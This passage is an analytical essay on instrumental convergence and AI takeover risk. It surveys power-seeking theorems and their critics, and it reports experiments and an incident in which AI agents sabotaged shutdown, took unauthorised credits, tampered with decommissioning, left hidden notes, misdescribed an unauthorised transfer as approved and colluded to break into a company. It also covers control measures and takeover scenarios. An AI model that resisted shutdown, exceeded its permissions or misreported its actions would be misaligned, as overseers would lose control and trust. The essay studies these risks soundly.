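A company that finds a fault in a model's goals can retrain the model or switch it off, unless the model prevents this. Many opponents of AGI argue that a sufficiently capable machine would try to prevent it, almost whatever its goals. They rely on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will share instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources. If they are right, their argument doesn't depend on knowing which goal training will produce. A machine whose goal was to plant trees and one whose goal was to translate poetry would both have reasons to stay switched on and to acquire money and electricity.

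### The shared goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, unless its designers took special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to. He described such drives, which don't require the robot to feel anything, as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *The Veto Variable*).

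Bostrom gave the claim its standard form four years later, in the paper that also contains the orthogonality thesis. His list of shared goals can be condensed to four. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to map every cave on Earth.

- *Survival.* The machine can't map caves after somebody has switched it off.
- *Unchanged goals.* If engineers retrained it to compose music, it would stop mapping. Judged by the goal it has now, that would be a bad result, so it has a reason to avoid retraining.
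- *Resources.* Money buys drones, and drones find caves.
- *Better abilities.* A machine that reasons better, or invents a better radar, will map more caves. (Bostrom counted better thinking and better technology separately.)

Philosophers dispute in particular the claim that an AGI would try to keep its goals unchanged. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, does find some tendency towards preserving them, but describes an exception in which a machine's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. The left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and the right button changes it back. The machine best achieves its original goal by pressing the left button whenever it can, even though each press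 changes that goal.

Later writers often call everything on this list "power". Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it is alive and none after it dies. Resources, information and better thinking all add to that power.

### A theorem about shutdown

Critics such as LeCun and Pinker suspected that people who told these stories were projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent has no built-in survival instinct. It follows an *optimal policy*, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

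A small example shows how their result works. An agent has to choose between accepting shutdown and continuing. If it accepts shutdown, it enters state S and stays there. If it continues, it can move to any one of three other states, A, B or C, and stay there. The agent is patient, so it cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up.

The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states, one to each, in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The optimal agent accepts shutdown only if S has the reward of 4, which is true of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 assignments. In the other 18, or three quarters, the best state is reached by choosing "continue", so the agent avoids shutdown even though no assignment gives survival any value of its own. If "continue" led to 99 states instead of three, the share would be 99%.

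Turner and colleagues use "most" in this counting sense. They take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards across the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions make each action the better one. They prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, the action leading to the larger set of final states is better in at least as many versions as the alternative. Shutdown is usually better in fewer versions, because it is a single state with no exit. In Pac-Man, for instance, the game ends on one screen if a ghost catches the player, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other situations. Escaping is therefore better under most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

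They also define "power" precisely. An agent's power in a given state is roughly the best reward it could go on to obtain, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can pick the best of three can expect 3/4. So in the example, the agent that continues has more power as well as a better chance of finding its favourite state.

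The theorem counters the objection that people are projecting human instincts onto machines, since it derives a tendency to avoid shutdown without assuming any such instinct. But it has been proved only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in complicated environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to these cases, but they haven't proved it.

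The count of 18 out of 24 also does not mean that a real system has a 75% chance of resisting shutdown. It would if engineers assigned rewards at random. An engineer who wants the agent to accept shutdown can put the 4 on S, and the 18 other arrangements then have no bearing on what that agent does. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Clark describes a later result by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that is somewhat closer to real training. It implies that an agent that has learned a goal that would have produced good behaviour during training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This result is mathematical, not experimental, and it assumes that training gives the system such a goal.

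Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and "continue" still leads to three, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in 75% of the arrangements. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland and stay there.

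It seems more plausible that a clever agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same thing than that the danger has such an easy solution. If so, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, which the original argument depended on.

Thorstad's other example is an old lady who needs help crossing the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If somebody swapped the two numbers, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of possible sets of values that would lead him to harm her, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have one of them. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. How far it reassures us about machines depends on whether training shapes their values as reliably as his upbringing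 shaped his, which the theorem doesn't address.

The theorem is also about avoiding shutdown, which a machine could do without intending to disempower humanity. A machine whose only goal was to save whales couldn't save them while switched off. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

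### Money and bank robbery

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom writes that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates this premise from the conclusion and adds a stronger claim, which anyone predicting a catastrophe needs.

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for many different goals.
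- *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Thorstad illustrates the differences with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he does pursue it, at least in that he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Fewer people rob banks than collect a salary, and very few try to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find ruling the world rather unappealing.

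So the usefulness of power doesn't show that an agent will sacrifice everything else to get it. Thorstad's other values hold him back. A defender of the resource-conversion argument can reply, correctly, that the paperclip maximiser has no other values to restrain it. But then the danger comes from a defect in the machine's goals, and instrumental convergence was attractive because it seemed to make the details of those goals unimportant. Convergence explains why a machine that cared nothing for people would be dangerous even if its goal had nothing to do with them, but it can't make a machine that cares about people act as if it didn't.

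### Agents with random goals

We might still be able to say something about an agent without knowing what it values. Gallow investigates this by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He doubts that a real machine's desires would be this random, since training a machine for a task presumably makes it more likely to want to do that task, but he grants the assumption to see whether the alarming conclusion would follow.

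Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving her own mind would just keep you waiting. Gallow argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims that a superintelligence would always acquire these things because the cost to it would be low is assuming something about its desires.

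He proves that in a single decision, random desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. If Sia can either keep calculating the digits of π or stop to dismantle humanity for its atoms, the chance that she prefers dismantling us is one half. That is a high chance, but it comes from the randomness of her desires and not from any special reason to want atoms.

When there are three or more options, or when one decision leads to another, Sia's choices do show some biases:

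- She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's illustrations, with three acts that differ in this respect, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
- She tends to preserve her own desires.
- She tends to choose acts that give her more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. A bias towards having more choices can coincide with a bias towards survival or power in a particular decision, but the two biases aren't the same. He concludes that these results give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

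Tarsney thinks the original idea has more truth in it. He defines an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including gambles such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. Suppose a traveller can have a rail pass for one region or, at the same price, a pass for the whole country. The national pass allows every journey the regional one does, so no traveller who cares only about journeys has a reason to prefer the regional pass, and some have a reason to prefer the national one. If we know nothing about a traveller, we should expect her to choose the national pass more often than not. Tarsney proves the equivalent for agents with randomly generated goals. Under a stricter definition, where the more powerful position extends the agent's range in every direction, he shows that such an agent is almost certain to choose that position and would even accept some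 risk to reach it.

He then explains why this may not help much in predicting what a machine will do. Real choices usually involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, like choosing between a pass for the north and a pass for the south. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent could be in either of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the value of each position to two agents, calculated from Tarsney's general formula.

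| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (worth 0) and is happy with the rest (worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome (worth 1) and dislikes the rest (worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the position that lets it rule out an outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the position that lets it favour an outcome. Neither position offers more power in a sense that would let us predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind of agent it is. Tarsney proves that no definition of power avoids this problem entirely.

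The most important exception, in his view, is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that cares only about outcomes can do no better than absolute power, and power that comes close is nearly as good. Instrumental convergence becomes much more informative if a future AI has a realistic chance of gaining such power. It may be relatively uninformative in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want.

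Even then, power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines a group of people ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so meek that they would accept any topping somebody else suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People and machines that want different things might not be so lucky. (Whether a machine that gained power over people would have a reason to kill them is a separate question.)

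### Where the three philosophers differ

Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. None of them denies that power, on some definition, would be useful to many agents, though Gallow notes that this becomes trivial if "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends easily. None of them claims to have shown that real AI systems will have random goals. Tarsney allows that future systems may predictably have values that disincline them to seek power, and Thorstad uses the example of the old lady to argue that agents capable of learning values could well turn out like that.

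Gallow and Tarsney disagree about how an agent with unknown goals would behave. Tarsney expects it to tend towards power when one position offers everything that another does. He thinks survival is normally such a case, because a living agent could always do nothing, which is all a dead one can do. Gallow allows his agent, Sia, to care about the difference between doing nothing and being dead. He describes the world so that two different acts never lead to exactly the same outcome, which means that the outcomes open to a surviving machine don't include those of a dead one. Sia could therefore have desires that favour death, and the simple argument that Sia would tend to choose survival no longer works.

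Thorstad and Tarsney disagree about how much power an agent would seek. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they would have to give up a great deal to get it or are already doing very well. Thorstad thinks most human beings wouldn't want to rule the world, and sees no good argument that machines would. They differ partly because Tarsney's agents care only about outcomes, while Thorstad's bank customer also cares how he achieves them. Tarsney admits that an aversion to seeking power would weaken his strongest result, but replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider an attraction to power just as likely.

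The case against AGI therefore depends heavily on whether the agents companies build will care about more than results. The usefulness of power gives an agent a reason to seek it, but an aversion to breaking rules or overriding people can outweigh that reason. Whether agents will have such an aversion depends on how they are trained, so no theorem about random goals can settle it. Gallow calls for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

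### Experiments on shutdown and resources

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes an experiment, reported in 2025, in which language models sometimes resisted shutdown. Researchers gave the models a series of maths problems and, midway through, asked them to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another experiment, agents playing chess against the powerful program Stockfish occasionally edited the board in their own favour, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play.

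A model in this test may sabotage its shutdown because it can't solve maths problems afterwards, but it also has two conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to stop. Similarly, an employee who is told to finish the accounts today, and then told that the office closes at four, may stay late without strongly wanting to be in the office. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) report in *Instrumental Choices* that the shutdown studies found high rates of sabotage, but that a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the exact wording. Conflicting or ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation for the models that were clearly told not to interfere.

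Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their own experiment to tell such explanations apart. They gave ten models seven tasks that a company might give a software agent. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team was about to exhaust its cloud budget, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the virtual machine on which the agent was analysing data was about to be decommissioned, and the agent could tamper with the shutdown controls to keep it running. Other shortcuts involved using an account with more computing power or leaving hidden notes for future sessions. Each task came in eight versions, and every model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

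The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. No other model exceeded 6.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks, including the two about budgets and decommissioning, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate:

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate (percentage points) |
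|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added to critical ones | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

In the basic version, where the official procedure was open and the shortcut was forbidden, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the procedure was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. Dramatic language about the stakes made almost no difference. The models were responding to whether the shortcut would help with the task, which is roughly what "instrumental" implies.

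Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of these cases. An audit confirmed that in 83 of the 86 the model took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limits before it acted. It may not have understood what it opened, however. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the official route blocked, but a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Judging from the differences between versions, 18 of the original 86 cases came from runs in which the rules permitted the shortcut, so the rate of actual disobedience was lower than 5.1%.

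In one run where the budget procedure was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5, in the same situation, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a version with vague rules, Gemini 3 Flash made an unauthorised transfer and then described it as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't regard such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users.

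This is modest support for instrumental convergence. The models sometimes broke the rules in realistic conditions, acquiring resources or disabling shutdown controls because it helped them complete the task in front of them. But the experiment didn't give them a wide range of final goals and check whether they sought power under all of them. The tasks were also short, and the models weren't dealing with real people. GPT-5.5's willingness to fail is also evidence that a capable model can leave a useful shortcut alone, much like Thorstad's bank customer, who would like the money but won't get it that way.

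### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they began to cooperate. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve legitimately, so the agents were in much the same position as the models whose official procedure Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had blocked.

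METR found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test scored them, rather than by stealing the answers. Understanding the scoring would help an agent score better, so this was an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the investigation, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September that the agents had also worked hard to get themselves better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that it was a general capability that might help the group. This is closer to what Omohundro described than anything in the earlier experiments, because the agents were acquiring resources before they had a particular use for them.

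The incident makes it harder to trust that a capable agent's other values will hold it back, because these agents didn't keep to legitimate means when they attacked Hugging Face. But the test itself required breaking into computers, so their error was partly about which computers they were allowed to attack. They also had a limited aim, a good result on the test, and METR's finding about their motives doesn't suggest that they wanted lasting control over anybody.

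In Thorstad's terms, this is evidence for Goal Pursuit, at serious expense to others, but not for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It is weaker evidence about what such agents would do with a better opportunity, because neither the July test nor the earlier experiments offered a model anything close to absolute power. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most informative when an agent has that kind of opportunity.

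## Whether an AGI that gained power would kill everyone

An AGI could come close to absolute power only by overcoming the people who tried to stop it. The extinction argument depends on two separate claims, that an AGI could do this and that it would then leave nobody alive. William the Conqueror overpowered the English in 1066, but most of them survived and paid him taxes. He might have behaved differently if he had had no use for them or their taxes.

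### Whether people could lose control

Control depends on relative power. A lifeguard can catch a child who swims out too far, but she couldn't catch an Olympic swimmer unless she had a boat. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a capability–control gap, which in simplified notation is

*G*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) − *K*(*t*).

*A* stands for what AI systems can do at time *t*, and *K* stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula is only shorthand. The gap between *A* and *K* may grow without harm if the safeguards had plenty of spare capacity, and it may already be unsafe even if it stays constant. People could also lose control of an AI that doesn't outperform them at everything, if many institutions used it for important decisions.

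The case that people would lose rests on speed, numbers and skill. An AI that does a week's work in an hour can change its plan many times before a committee meets. It takes years to train an engineer, but a company with one AI engineer can run as many copies as it has chips for. Skill matters most in work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. *The Problem*, an essay warning about superintelligence, gives a reason to expect AI's skill to keep growing. The birth canal limits the size of human brains, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. An AI is therefore unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

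AI systems also help to build their successors. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code needn't mean proportionately better AI. The company says full recursive self-improvement is possible but not inevitable, and that it might increase the risk of losing control of AI.

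The arguments above compare an AI with people who have no AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critics of extinction forecasts, think the right comparison is with people who do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and not intelligence. Human beings have become vastly more powerful since prehistoric times with almost the same brains, because they built tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool. They also see few tasks in which human slowness is decisive. In a nuclear reactor, for instance, automatic equipment handles the parts that need superhuman speed, and people remain in charge of the whole.

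Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, and they want to prevent capable systems from becoming powerful. An organisation can give a system access only to what it needs for its job, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. People worried about superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will become powerful anyway, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals.

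Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies try out new systems on unimportant work first. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question.

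They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Either prediction could turn out false, but success at raising money for charity would not refute the second, since people often give to charity voluntarily.

This is the most developed case for expecting people to stay in control, but it has two weak points. It assumes that the AI helping people acts in their interest, but a monitoring system trained on the same data and by the same methods as the system it monitors may have the same fault. It also assumes that failures during testing have no effects outside the test. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during tests. In an unusually permissive test, an Anthropic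 agent tried to deceive a real software developer, though with no known harm. These models were far from able to overpower anyone, but a company can't rely on testing to catch a dangerous system if the system can do harm while being tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because they think new technologies spread over decades, which gives institutions time to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that they are too quick to infer from AI's gradual impacts that it is continuous with past technologies. Gradual change may still do serious harm, and slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time to prepare.

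### Dependence on people and the difficulty of extinction

Even a very capable AI would at first depend on the people it might harm. Its chips need electricity, and people have to mine the copper, repair the power lines and deliver the spare parts. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who besides driving inspect and repair their vehicles, secure the freight and spend hours doing paperwork and waiting for loading bays. Those parts of the job are much harder to automate than motorway driving. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots for such work would soon lose power and stop running.

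In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers started from the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to refute it by considering nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

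They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they couldn't rule it out. Nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and the team thought that a few thousand could revive the species. To succeed, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
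- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people once society had started to collapse

The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these four capabilities. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he finds it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The difficulty of reaching the last survivors matters less if the AI is already in charge. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that such an AI would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plan. An AI's dependence on human labour also protects people only until machines can do the work. It might first gain power through people who obeyed it and replace them later.

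RAND's first condition also limits how far its findings apply to resource conversion. Vermeer's team asked what would happen if an AI set out to exterminate people using threats that already exist. The paperclip maximiser doesn't aim to exterminate people. It might kill them through the side effects of an industry much larger than any on Earth today, and RAND's scenarios don't cover that.

### What changes with many AI systems

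If several AI systems of similar strength had different goals, no single one could easily seize control, because it would have to contend with the others. People might also find allies among them. Tarsney made the related point that seeking power is risky for agents with strong competitors.

But multiple systems wouldn't necessarily be rivals. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, worked together. Copies of one model may work together because they have the same goals. Systems from different companies might also find it easier to divide the world between themselves than to defend people's claim to it. If they did fight, they would be fighting where people live. Rivalry could therefore make it less likely that one machine takes over, but more likely that people die if machines do take over.

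### Why an indifferent machine might kill

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *But why would the AI kill us?* why he wouldn't expect an AGI to leave people alone if it had defeated them and didn't care about them at all.

Living things contain energy, and Soares argues that the machine would gain by taking it if it could get more than it spent on collecting it. He says this holds even though there is far more energy elsewhere, because the machine could mine asteroids as well.

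A machine trying to collect as much energy as possible might also surround the sun with collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. The Earth would then freeze, killing everyone even if the machine never attacked anyone directly.

Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a match for the first even if humanity were not. He thinks it would be easier for the first machine to get rid of people than to watch them forever or protect everything against whatever they built next. In the discussion below his post, another reader countered that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with the person's own body.

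People sometimes object that humans haven't exterminated cows. According to Soares, this is partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the remaining horses exist because some people like them. An AI that liked people in that way might keep them too, but it wouldn't be indifferent to them.

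### A worked example with waste heat

A machine could also kill people through heat. We can assume that humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power and that the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. To get the second figure, we multiply the roughly 1,360 watts that sunlight delivers to each square metre facing it by the area of the Earth's disc, about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The Earth reflects about 30% of that light into space, which leaves roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

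Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Energy use would have to grow 6,000-fold to match the sunlight, which would take between twelve doublings (4,096-fold) and thirteen (8,192-fold).

The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Seen from space, it radiates as if it were at about 255 kelvin, or −18°C. (The surface is warmer because of the atmosphere.) If industry adds *E* terawatts of heat, the warming is approximately

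255 × [(1 + *E*/120,000)^(1/4) − 1].

When *E* is 120,000, the quantity in round brackets is 2. Its fourth root is about 1.19, so the planet warms by about 48 degrees.

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,120 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 10 |
| 12 | 81,920 | 35 |
| 12.6 | 120,000 | 48 |

The arithmetic behind these results leaves out feedbacks that a climate forecast would include, such as the extra water vapour from warmer oceans, which would trap more heat. It also assumes that the energy is new to the Earth, for example from nuclear reactors, since a solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway.

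After eight doublings, industry would use 256 times as much energy as today, but the warming would still be of a size that climate scientists already discuss. Nearly all the harm would come from the last few doublings, which would make most of the planet uninhabitable. The machine could avoid that harm by doing the rest of its growing in space, so it matters how much it would give up by growing there instead of on Earth.

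### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano answered Soares in a comment. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He complained that Soares hadn't put numbers on anything. He also thought Soares hadn't addressed the crux, which was whether an AI would care even a tiny amount about people.

Christiano guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. The largest part of that gain is time saved. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, which he considers a more important and more plausible danger than the Dyson sphere. Keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down, probably by closer to a month than a year. The delay would be hours or days if AI developed extremely fast, which he finds implausible. Even a month's delay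 would lose the AI very little of what it could later reach in space.

The energy in living things is smaller still, and negligible compared with the delay. If the machine is very powerful, the danger that people would build a rival is also negligible. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. For a weaker AI, though, killing people might be the easiest way to win.

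If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very slight preference for or against their survival could decide whether they live. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more on protecting the environment, on avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about, and even on treating fictional characters well. Christiano finds it hard to believe that an AI would certainly lack any such concern for the civilisation that created it. Its preferences would probably be messy, as people's are, and nobody has given an example of an intelligent system that would reliably not care.

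He adds that even an AI that didn't care about people might have a reason to spare them, because somebody might reward it for doing so. People would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive, and a civilisation that had kept control of its machines might simulate worlds in which AIs believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might decide that kindness was a precaution that required little sacrifice. Soares says that one of the theories behind this kind of bargaining has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him, but the argument from slight concern doesn't depend on it.

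The extinction argument tends to combine two decisions, whether to take power from people and whether to kill them. By Christiano's numbers, a machine that has already taken power might increase its resources by only a billionth by killing people as well, so even slight concern for their lives could outweigh the gain. It could therefore spare them even if it cared too little about them to leave them in charge.

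He doesn't conclude that people would be safe. He lists three causes of death that he considers likelier than indifference:

- *Conflict between AI systems.* A few days' delay costs a whole society of machines almost nothing in the long run, but it could cost one of them the war. This is the cause he thinks most likely.
- *A difficult takeover.* A relatively weak AI might make threats and carry them out, or find no way to be sure of people except by killing them.
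- *Other preferences.* An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or simply dislike people.

The first of these reverses the usual comparison between one AI and many. A single AI that rules securely can accept a month's delay, while an AI with a neighboring rival may not be able to.

Soares agreed with parts of this. He doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He also insisted that his post answered a narrower question about what an AI would do if it were *utterly* indifferent. On that question the two are not far apart. They disagree about whether a machine that had escaped human control would be utterly indifferent. That depends on its goals, and showing that it would be inefficient to leave people alive doesn't settle what those goals would be.

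### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI that cared slightly about people might still give them none of its resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers several ways this could happen. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a much greater loss than a billionth of its resources. Several AIs might be in an industrial race that they couldn't agree to slow down. Or an AI might never get around to helping people. Human organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take almost no resources, and an AI might be similar.

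One reader of Greenblatt's post gave an example with numbers. A machine gets 1,000 units of value from using a star for its own purposes and 10 from whatever people would do with the star. It also loses 1 unit for every living person it kills. The machine would give people no stars, even though it places some value on their use of them, because it gets more value from using each star itself. But it would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, which is as much as it gets from 8 million stars. It would therefore keep them alive as long as this meant giving up fewer than 8 million stars.

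Survival therefore depends on what the machine cares about as well as how much. Even a slight aversion to killing people could save everyone, though a slight wish for people to flourish might do nothing for them. The reader thought there was about a 1% chance that training would produce a suitable preference in a machine that had nevertheless taken over.

In another objection, Soares grants that an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something *like* people, but he expects it to remake them to suit its taste. People who decided to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. People also liked wolves enough to keep some, and over many generations bred them into pugs. An AI that was fond of humans might similarly fill the world with an optimised facsimile of humanity, which Soares doesn't count as survival.

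This is a serious objection to relying on a machine's fondness for people, because a machine with enough power could probably find something it liked better. The objection is weaker if the machine is averse to killing. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill an old dog would not do so to replace it with a puppy, even if they would enjoy the puppy's company more. It is uncertain whether training would produce a lasting aversion of that kind, and the economics of stars does not settle the question.

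Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, maintain that an AI would most likely consume the Earth for its resources. They discuss exceptions on the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, and explain that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him. Soares has also acknowledged that people might get a small future somewhere, perhaps in a zoo run by aliens. He didn't explore this much because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe.

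Some readers thought this mattered more than he allowed, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. One reader compared the claim that everyone will almost certainly die to a climate activist's claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everybody, as an example of how a justified warning can still overstate the danger.

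### Two estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he reached the numbers.

He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. That gives

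0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

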